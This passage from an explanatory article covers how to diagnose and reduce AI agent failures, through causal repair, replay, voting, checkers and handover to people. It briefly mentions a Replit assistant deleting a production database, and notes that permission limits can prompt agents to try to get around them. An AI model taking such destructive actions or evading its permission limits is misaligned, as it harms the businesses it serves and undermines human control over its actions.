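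That rule identifies only one step, but a failure may depend on two. Shah constructed an artificial case in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the program repeats it. Restarting the failed run at the first step repeats both steps, so the probability of failure falls from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points. Restarting at the second step repeats only that step, so the probability falls to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The two drops add up to 161 points, although repeating both steps lowers the probability by only 91.

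The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, corrects the double counting. The calculation starts with both steps free to vary, which gives a failure probability of 9%. Holding either step at its faulty version raises the probability to 30%, and holding the other as well raises it to 100%. A step therefore contributes 21 percentage points if it is held first and 70 if it is held second. The average is 45.5 points for each step, and Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases like this one, where the right answer is known.

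An engineer can also change what the agent sees instead of what it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026), who took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. An analyst reading only the original transcript would have seen that the model overlooked an error, but couldn't have told that the claim's apparent source mattered.

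Such edits need care if the agent has already acted. If the refund agent has paid the wrong amount, an engineer who removes the mistake from the conversation but leaves the payment in the database creates a situation that could never have arisen.

### How well models diagnose failures

Canale and Soulis used causal repair to compare how well 13 models diagnose failures. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which small models acted as agents handling late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A program compared the final refunds, emails and stock levels with the correct ones, so the scores didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

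A failure counted as systematic only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, including the original, and succeeded in at most one of five placebo reruns. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Each of the 13 models was given the full trace, was told that the run had failed, and proposed one replacement action.

xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3 (22 to 43). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the study doesn't establish which model is best. The four Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its setting.

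The models' overall success rate is more informative than their ranking. A single action proposed by a current model can often rescue a run that would otherwise almost certainly fail. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair, perhaps because these failures combined several independent mistakes.

The results also give reasons to distrust scores based on labels. If the researchers had scored each model by how often it chose the same step as most of the others, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. The last step was the right place to intervene in some runs, but when the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol always correct it, the model's causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

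A diagnosis of a single failure is much less stable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice, its overall score changed by only 3.5 points. But the second diagnosis identified a different step in 26% of cases, and the score for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. An engineer who needs to explain one important failure should therefore ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

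The same benchmark tested whether a model that explains failures well can also prevent them. A supervisor model followed each run as it happened, saw every irreversible action before the agent carried it out, and could replace one of them. It didn't know whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that had succeeded.

Four models were tested both at diagnosing failures afterwards and at supervising the agent. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points as a diagnostician but only 30.6 as a supervisor, and the difference remained after correction. The other three models showed no clear gap. Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. A gap in one model out of four is weak evidence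 of a general pattern, but it shows that a good diagnostician isn't necessarily a good supervisor.

All of this evidence comes from one simulated company, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Causal repair also identifies what would fix one run, while a redesign has to work across many. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either step can be the right place to repair that run, but replacing the amount at step 40 helps only one customer, while changing the harness so that the agent doesn't skip the policy could help many. Replay can confirm that a correction works in a given run, but the engineer still has to work out which general change would have the same effect.

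### When a restored run differs from the original

Replay assumes that the restored state is the one in which the original failure occurred. In a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this assumption can fail unnoticed. They saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and restored five copies of each. Every copy had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model could add variation.

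The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The differences came from the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence determined by a starting number called the seed. The researchers had restored the seed but not the program's position in the sequence, so the tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Once they restored the position too, every copy matched the original.

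Comparing the restored copies with one another would therefore have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unaltered reference run. They found no such measurement in the earlier replay studies they examined.

The practical damage may be small. The final result was the same in all of their comparisons because the fixed program tried again when a tool failed. Nobody has measured whether such differences would divert a real model. The comparison between the correction and the placebo is still fair if both start from the same restored copy, though it may describe a slightly different situation from the one that failed.

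Canale and Soulis avoid most of the problem because their simulated company contains no randomness. Before each intervention, they also repeat every recorded action and check that every result matches the original. This would be harder for an airline whose agent sends emails and payments that nobody can take back. To replay the agent's actions, the airline would need copies of the booking and payment systems that behave like the real ones.

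### Causes outside the model

When an agent gives a bad answer, the fault may be in the software and hardware that run the model rather than in the model itself. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures reported by people who ran or fine-tuned open models on their own machines. The researchers started from 5,302 reports on the official GitHub pages of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Two annotators assigned each failure a symptom and a root cause, using the logs, screenshots and discussion with the developers.

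Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, and wrong or poor output 33.9%. The annotators traced 45.7% of the failures to the environment, such as incompatible software versions, and 25.4% to the user's configuration. In one typical case, a user tried to load a model saved for two graphics processors on a machine set up for one.

These shares don't apply to an airline that rents a model over the internet, since the provider handles most of the installation. GitHub reports are also skewed towards problems that users expect developers to solve, and a crash is easier to report than a slightly worse answer. The link between symptoms and causes is more useful for diagnosis. Crashes were mostly caused by problems in the environment, while wrong output was a typical sign of defects in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a model processes. Someone who saw only the output could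 easily mistake a tokenizer defect for a weakness of the model.

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on several weeks in which some users had received worse answers from its Claude models. The company traced the decline to three infrastructure bugs, which retraining the model would not have fixed. One of the bugs sent some requests to servers configured for a different length of input.

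Earlier work can also cause a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repair a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the code left by earlier repairs. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to this inherited state.

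These cases suggest an easy test in which the engineer swaps one component and keeps the rest. If a failure disappears when the same model runs on another server, the server is the likely cause. If it persists when a different model runs in the same harness, the engineer should examine the harness. This second test would have revealed the missing import in Princeton's harness at once, because no model could have opened the Excel files.

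### What engineers found useful

Replay takes effort, so most teams will start with a written diagnosis, increasingly one written by a language model. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues asked six practitioners at Westermo, a Swedish maker of industrial network equipment, to assess such diagnoses. The failures came from nightly tests of network devices, not from an AI system, but finding a cause in long logs is much the same task.

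The reports came from agents based on GPT-5.4 that could search the test records and logs. Even when practitioners rejected the proposed cause, they valued the log entries cited as evidence because the entries gave them a place to start. They also liked the suggested next steps. They had little use for the long accounts of the agents' reasoning and found the confidence values hard to interpret.

Participants worried most that the agent would report a plausible but wrong cause. One said that if the agent describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there." A bad diagnosis can therefore be worse than none, because it can influence where an engineer looks even after they have put the report aside.

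The researchers also compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents, running each 30 times on two failures. The practitioners saw no consistent difference in quality, but the single agent took about 40 seconds instead of 130 and cost about half as much. Its conclusions also varied less between runs, though they could have been consistently wrong. The study covered only two failures, had no independent confirmation of their causes and made no comparison with manual work, so it can't show that the reports were accurate or saved time.

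A correct diagnosis can also rest on poor evidence. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that look for the causes of cloud service outages, cites a related benchmark called OpenRCA 2.0. Agents in that benchmark named a correct faulty service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom only 61.5% of the time. An engineer who checks only the named cause would miss that difference, which is another reason to ask for evidence that people can inspect.

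### From cause to change

Lu and colleagues also offer some guidance on where to look first. They analysed 5,000 runs from nine agent frameworks (the harnesses), and later tested six of the frameworks with two different models. The mix of failure types differed less between two models in the same framework than between frameworks.

MAST's data fit this pattern. Cemri and colleagues ran programming tasks in the MetaGPT framework and found 39% fewer system-design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the framework made a larger difference. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but more failures in checking results.

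Both findings rest on labels from finished traces and on few models, so they can't prove that the harness causes most failures. They are still a good reason to examine the harness before paying for a new model or more training, particularly because prompts and tools are cheaper to change. Lu and colleagues used their failure types to design a prototype called DiagGuard, which adds checks to an agent's work.

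The table below matches common types of cause with the evidence that would point to them and the change to try first.

| Type of cause | Evidence that points to it | Change to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Defective task or grader | A person finds that the rejected result was correct | Correct the task or grader and leave the agent alone |
| Servers, software versions or configuration | The failure disappears when the same model runs elsewhere | Repair the installation |
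| Missing tool, unclear prompt or lost information | The failure persists with other models, and supplying what was missing repairs the run | Change the harness |
| Unchecked irreversible action | Replacing that action repairs the run | Add a check or hand the decision to a person |
| Chance error by the model | Placebo reruns often succeed | Run the task several times and compare the results |
| Skill that the model lacks | The failure persists in other harnesses, and no single correction repairs it | Use another model or train this one further |

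## Running the system several times and voting

If an airline's refund agent fails a request in some runs and handles it correctly in others, the simplest change is to run it several times and accept the most common answer. This requires no new model or detailed diagnosis, but wrong runs must be in the minority, and a program must be able to check whether two answers are the same. That is easy for yes-or-no decisions and dollar amounts, but hard for apology letters, which will differ even when they are all good. The runs also have to propose the refund without issuing it, or the customer may be refunded more than once.

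### What a majority vote gains

Suppose the agent decides yes or no and is wrong with probability p, independently in each run. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are wrong, which has probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

At p = 5%, this is about 0.7%, so two extra runs remove about 85% of the failures. If the answer is an amount, voting can prevent even more failures, because two wrong runs may produce different amounts. Then there is no majority, and the airline can pass the request to a clerk.

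The formula assumes that every request is equally difficult. Suppose instead that the agent handles nine requests in ten perfectly and fails the tenth half the time. Its average failure rate is still 5%. But on the difficult requests, three runs are like three tosses of a coin, and the majority is wrong half the time. Voting therefore leaves the failure rate at 5%, while the airline pays for three runs per request.

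The same 5% can lead to very different results, depending on how the failures are spread:

| How the failures are spread | One run | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 5% of the time | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A quarter of tasks fail 20% of the time | 5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| A tenth of tasks fail half the time | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A sixteenth of tasks fail 80% of the time | 5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

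Voting favors the agent's more common answer to each task, so with enough runs the agent will almost always succeed on tasks it usually gets right and almost always fail on those it usually gets wrong. This takes many more runs when the agent is right about half the time. The Princeton study's hypothetical agent denied the same refund in two runs out of five. If it wrongly denies that refund 40% of the time, a majority vote over three runs will still deny it 35% of the time, and it would take about 130 runs to reduce that to 1%.

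An airline that has already run each test task five times can estimate the benefit of voting without running any more. Five runs contain ten possible groups of three. If two of the five runs failed, three of the ten groups have a wrong majority. If three failed, seven do, and if four or five failed, all ten do. Averaging these shares over all tasks estimates the failure rate of a three-run vote.

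### Why failures coincide

Let θ be the probability that the agent fails on a particular task, and p the average of θ over all tasks. If two runs of a task are independent, both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all tasks, this is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where the variance, Var(θ), measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they don't differ, the variance is zero and only p² remains. In the coin-toss example, p² is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0225, so both runs fail on 2.5% of tasks. Once one run has failed, the probability that the next one fails too is 50%, not 5%.

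Eckhardt and Lee applied this reasoning in 1985 to programs written by separate teams. In their case, θ is the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs tend to fail together on inputs that are difficult for everyone. This is a problem for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the versions vote on each output.

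Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe and repeat their experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In the original, 27 students at two universities separately wrote their own versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

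Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents based on 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, this happened on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 5.

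An especially common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which the specification requires. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they lie almost in a line. Different agents made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting helped despite the shared mistakes. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and the 17,296 possible groups of three failed on an average of 131. But one bad program, which two good programs can always outvote, accounted for 10,469 of the single-program failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the benefit for a typical program was much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131. The share that never failed rose only moderately, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

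### Whether different models make different mistakes

Instead of running one model three times, an engineer could ask three different models. Two models A and B both fail on a share of tasks equal to

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail more often on the same tasks. It can be negative if they have different weaknesses, whereas a single model's variance can't be negative.

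In practice, models share many weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

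Random choice is a low baseline for comparison because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and it attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. But flawed questions are unlikely to explain a tendency that appears across thousands of questions.

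Two studies from 2026 compared a vote with the best single model:

| Test | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Questions about images, 17 models | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

The legal results come from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An airline that replaced the best model with this vote would pay for 15 models and get worse answers. The second row comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which used a weighted vote. Five of its 17 models belonged to one family, and on some questions they made the same error and outvoted the best model's correct answer. Giving each family one vote would be a sensible precaution.

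The last column of the table is the highest accuracy possible for any method that picks one of the models' answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes this ceiling as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which every model is wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed the same 17, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Some of those 17 might have had faulty answer keys. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted a β of only about 2%.

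Correlations between pairs can't determine β, as a small example shows. Suppose each of three models fails two tasks out of four:

| | Model A fails | Model B fails | Model C fails | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 1 and 3 | Tasks 1 and 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Second case | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 1 and 3 | Tasks 2 and 3 | 100% | 25% |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one failure. In the second case, at least one model is right on each task, so the ceiling is a perfect score, but the vote does much worse because two of the three models are wrong on each of three tasks. Reaching the ceiling would require a checker that can identify the one right answer on those tasks.

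Choosing a model in advance for each question didn't work well either. Chen tried four programs that did this for a pool of 15 models. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. When GPT-5 mini made the choice, it sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its theoretical benefit voting achieves in practice. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved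 only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

Mixing models therefore reduced shared failures but didn't necessarily beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. The exact figures may differ for newer models.

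The studies disagree about whether better models fail in more similar ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors. The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only identical wrong answers, but two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. An airline can't tell from general benchmarks which result applies to its system, so it should first measure its best single model, then look for others that are nearly as good and fail on different refund requests. Chen found that diversity helped when the models were of similar quality.

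### A million steps without an error

Voting can make a much larger difference on a long task, where small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

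The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to transfer the stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that models asked for the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

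The researchers' system, MAKER, works in three ways:

1. It makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, so it never has to work through a long history.
2. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.
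3. It discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format and asks again. The researchers had noticed that such responses were often signs of confused reasoning.

To calculate the probability of success, let p now be the probability that a single vote is right, and suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Exchanging the right and wrong votes produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. One of the two answers must eventually win, which gives

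P(one step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the task has s steps and their errors are independent, the probability of completing all of them is

P(all steps correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, a run that requires a two-vote lead at each step almost certainly fails. A three-vote lead succeeds about 34% of the time, and a four-vote lead about 99%. Going from three to four adds only about one call per step, raising the average from 3.1 to 4.1. Each extra vote required makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

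Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random steps whose correct moves they knew. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models. Its error rate on responses of normal length was around one in a thousand. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes should produce a flawless run about 99.9% of the time, and MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right.

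The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers partly checked. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that was wrong both times. That makes widespread shared errors unlikely, but a sample of 10,000 can easily miss a few difficult steps among a million.

The full run did contain such steps. When the researchers counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding both kinds of response removed some of these shared errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Removing them hardly changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but they were concentrated on the steps where voting was most likely to fail.

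One step needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read a stack from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The answers proposed the same move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as two separate answers. If they had matched, the wrong move would have been harder to outvote.

One complete run is weak evidence of how often the whole system would succeed, since a system that fails half the time would still have a 50% chance of a perfect first run. The individual steps are better evidence. After the third round of votes, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

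### How far the result carries beyond the puzzle

The prompt gave the model a rule for choosing every move, so the model only had to apply it. A short conventional program could do the same, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to study whether a model can carry out a known plan, separately from whether it can devise one. Each step had exactly one right answer, the information it needed fitted into a short prompt, and the steps were about equally difficult.

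Few real tasks have all these properties, and a single bad step can ruin the result. Suppose that a single run gets one of the million steps right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With a required lead of four votes, the system gets that step right about 16% of the time, so its chance of completing the whole task falls from 99% to 16%. Raising the required lead to ten votes lowers the step's success rate to less than 2%. In refund work, an ambiguous rule could easily create a step like this.

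Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that the same phrase doesn't cause the same mistake each time. This is plausible, since the Princeton study found that rephrased instructions changed many agents' accuracy. However, Nogueira and colleagues got almost no benefit from different prompt styles when models wrote code. An engineer would have to test rewording on the steps that fail.

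In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini multiply large numbers without giving it the steps in advance. The model chose how to split each problem into smaller ones, and further calls to it voted on the proposed splits, the partial answers and the way to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. It did better than a single agent, but multiplication has one right answer and well-known methods for reaching it.

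Ordinary office work needs far fewer steps, so a small lead may be enough. If a refund takes 20 steps and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of refunds without an error. If errors are independent, requiring a two-vote lead at each step would raise this to 99.8% and would take about two calls per step. Voting is a good way to find the cancellation time in an email but a poor way to decide whether an angry message counts as a cancellation, because the runs may share the same misunderstanding.

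### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the company Lyzr (2026) claim in *The Six Sigma Agent* that voting made their system very reliable on business tasks. They applied it to invoices, customer support and contracts. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

The system divides a task into small actions and gives each action to five agents, which can use different inexpensive models. It groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer, and chooses from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the votes, the system adds more agents, up to 13. The paper reports that defects fell from 50,000 per million with a single agent to 3.4, at 80% lower cost.

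The paper presents these defect rates as experimental results, but according to its appendix, they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". That is the same kind of calculation as 3p² − 2p³, extended to more agents. The paper doesn't give the number of actions tested. At 3.4 defects per million, the researchers would have needed to check about 300,000 actions to expect one defect.

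The calculation also has an error. If each agent fails independently 5% of the time, a majority of 13 fails about 1.0 times per million, not 3.4. A larger problem is that the headline figure ignores correlated failures, although the paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. Its own formula for this case is

failure rate ≤ (1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where ρ is the correlation, P is the failure rate of the vote with independent errors, and p is the failure rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the limit is about 4,000 defects per million, more than a thousand times the claimed figure. Adding agents barely helps, because it reduces P but leaves ρp unchanged. To guarantee 3.4 defects per million with 13 agents, this formula would require a correlation below about 0.00005. The paper says that a correlation of about 0.99 would be tolerable.

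The published procedure doesn't match the 13-agent calculation either. The algorithm accepts a three-to-two result without adding agents because three votes out of five are exactly 60%, although the text elsewhere describes such votes as contested. Three matching wrong answers among the first five would therefore win, which happens about 1,160 times per million if the agents' errors are independent and the wrong answers always match.

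Meyerson and colleagues also used a formula that assumes independence, but they compared it with repeated runs and a complete task whose correct answers they knew. Patel and colleagues used business tasks much closer to an airline's work, but their evidence for the claimed reliability is a calculation. They acknowledge that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required knowledge that none of the agents had.

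One of its examples suggests a more modest use of voting, to flag cases for human review. Five agents split three to two over whether a security problem was critical, so a person reviewed the case. An airline could likewise send split votes on refunds to a clerk, but it would still miss cases where every run gives the same wrong answer.

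## Adding checks, limits and handover to people

If every run of the refund agent proposes $480 for a ticket that cost $240, a majority vote will approve it. Comparing the amount with the payment record would expose the mistake. Engineers can build such checks into the harness, along with limits on the agent's actions and rules for passing a case to a person. Each change addresses a different cause of failure but can also introduce new failures.

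| Change | Cause it answers | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Checker before an irreversible action | The agent acts on a mistake that was visible in time | Good actions blocked |
| Fixed code instead of a model's decision | The model applies a clear rule wrongly in some runs | A coding mistake that affects every case, or an unusual case forced into the rule |
| Clarifying question | A request or message leaves something out | Delay, needless questions, wrong answers that the agent then trusts |
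| Restart | The run has gone off course by chance | Good runs thrown away, payments or emails sent twice |
| Narrower permissions | The agent can do more than its job requires | Legitimate tasks that stall, attempts to get around the limit |
| Handover at low confidence | The case needs knowledge or authority that the agent lacks | Queues, clerks' own mistakes, confident errors that nobody reviews |

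The airline can use a line of code instead of a language model to check whether 24 hours remain before departure. The code gives the same answer every time, which removes chance failures from that decision. But if the comparison in that line is wrong, every customer who cancels exactly 24 hours ahead gets the wrong answer, whereas a model might have got some of those cases right. The result can also be wrong if a model misreads the cancellation time in an email and passes it to the code.

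Narrower permissions limit the damage from mistakes but don't make them rarer. An agent that can refund at most $300 will misread the policy just as often as before. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database couldn't have done so with read-only access.

### What an imperfect checker achieves

Let p be the agent's failure rate before the check, c the share of bad outputs that the checker blocks, and b the share of good outputs that it blocks by mistake. The bad outputs that get through are p(1 − c) of the total, and the good ones are (1 − p)(1 − b). Therefore

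failure rate among released outputs = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

share blocked = pc + (1 − p)b.

Suppose the checker blocks 90% of bad refunds and 5% of good ones. The table shows what happens to 2,000 requests if the agent fails on 8% of them, and if its failure rate later falls to 1%.

| | Agent fails 8% of the time | Agent fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds released | 16 | 2 |
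| Good refunds released | 1,748 | 1,881 |
| Bad refunds blocked | 144 | 18 |
| Good refunds blocked | 92 | 99 |
| Failure rate among released refunds | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of all refunds blocked | 11.8% | 5.9% |

Dividing bad releases by good ones shows that the check multiplies the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), by (1 − c)/(1 − b). Here that ratio is about 0.105, so the odds fall by a factor of about 9.5, whatever the agent's original failure rate. A checker that blocks the same share of good and bad outputs doesn't reduce the failure rate.

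The low failure rate among released refunds excludes the customers whose refunds the checker blocked. If nobody handles those cases, wrong refunds fall from 160 to 16, but 236 customers get no answer. If clerks handle them and get 2% wrong, that adds about 5 failures, for a total of 21 in 2,000.

The check also becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. The share of blocked refunds that are good rises from 39% with the weaker agent to 85% with the better one, and a clerk who usually finds nothing wrong may start approving cases without reading them. If each review costs $5, the check pays for itself when a bad refund costs more than about $8 with the weaker agent, or $32.50 with the better one.

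A second checker would multiply the odds by 0.105 again, but only if the two made independent mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding judges does little to catch such answers. Suppose a third of the agent's wrong refunds are convincing enough to get past a judge 80% of the time, and the rest get past it 5% of the time. One judge lets through 30% of the wrong refunds, and so does a majority vote of three, because it catches more of the obvious mistakes but passes more of the convincing ones.

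Repeating the same check has a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations by one checker raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging removes random variation but not a consistent bias. Adding judges can make the released answers worse if voting increases false approvals by a larger factor than correct approvals. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions. An airline that wants a second check should therefore use different evidence, such as the payment record, before adding another judge of the same text.

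### Why more attempts stop helping

The airline could send a blocked refund back to the agent instead of passing it to a clerk, and repeat this until a proposal passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first explained why this approach has a limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Each new attempt could produce a right answer, but it could also produce a wrong one that passes.

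Let g = (1 − p)(1 − b) be the probability that one attempt gives a good output that passes, and w = p(1 − c) the probability that it gives a bad output that passes. If the agent makes up to N independent attempts and the harness releases the first that passes, then

P(good output released) = [g / (g + w)] × [1 − (1 − g − w)ᴺ].

Iyengar proves an equivalent formula. The second factor is the probability that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so more attempts can't raise the result above g/(g + w).

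On an easy request, this ceiling is close to 100%. But suppose the agent gets a certain request wrong 95% of the time, and the checker is the one described above:

| Attempts allowed | Good refund released | Bad refund released | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 24.6% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 26.2% | 52.3% | 21.5% |
| Unlimited | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

With one attempt, a clerk sees most of these requests. With ten, the customer gets a wrong refund more than half the time.

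Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two programming benchmarks. The benchmarks' original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on the other. Among programs that passed the checker, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

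The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. Easy tasks usually pass early, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, on which a pass is more likely to be false. For some weak models, the best number was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was greater than the value of a correct one.

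These models are now old, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose checker passes some wrong answers. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs imposes no such ceiling, because w is zero.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck mathematical answers that had passed an automatic checker. The more attempts a model had needed, the more often the passing answer was wrong, and language-model judges underestimated the problem. For example, if a checker passes all right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and only one answer in ten passes, 47% of the passing answers are wrong. An airline could reasonably allow two or three attempts and then hand the case to a clerk.

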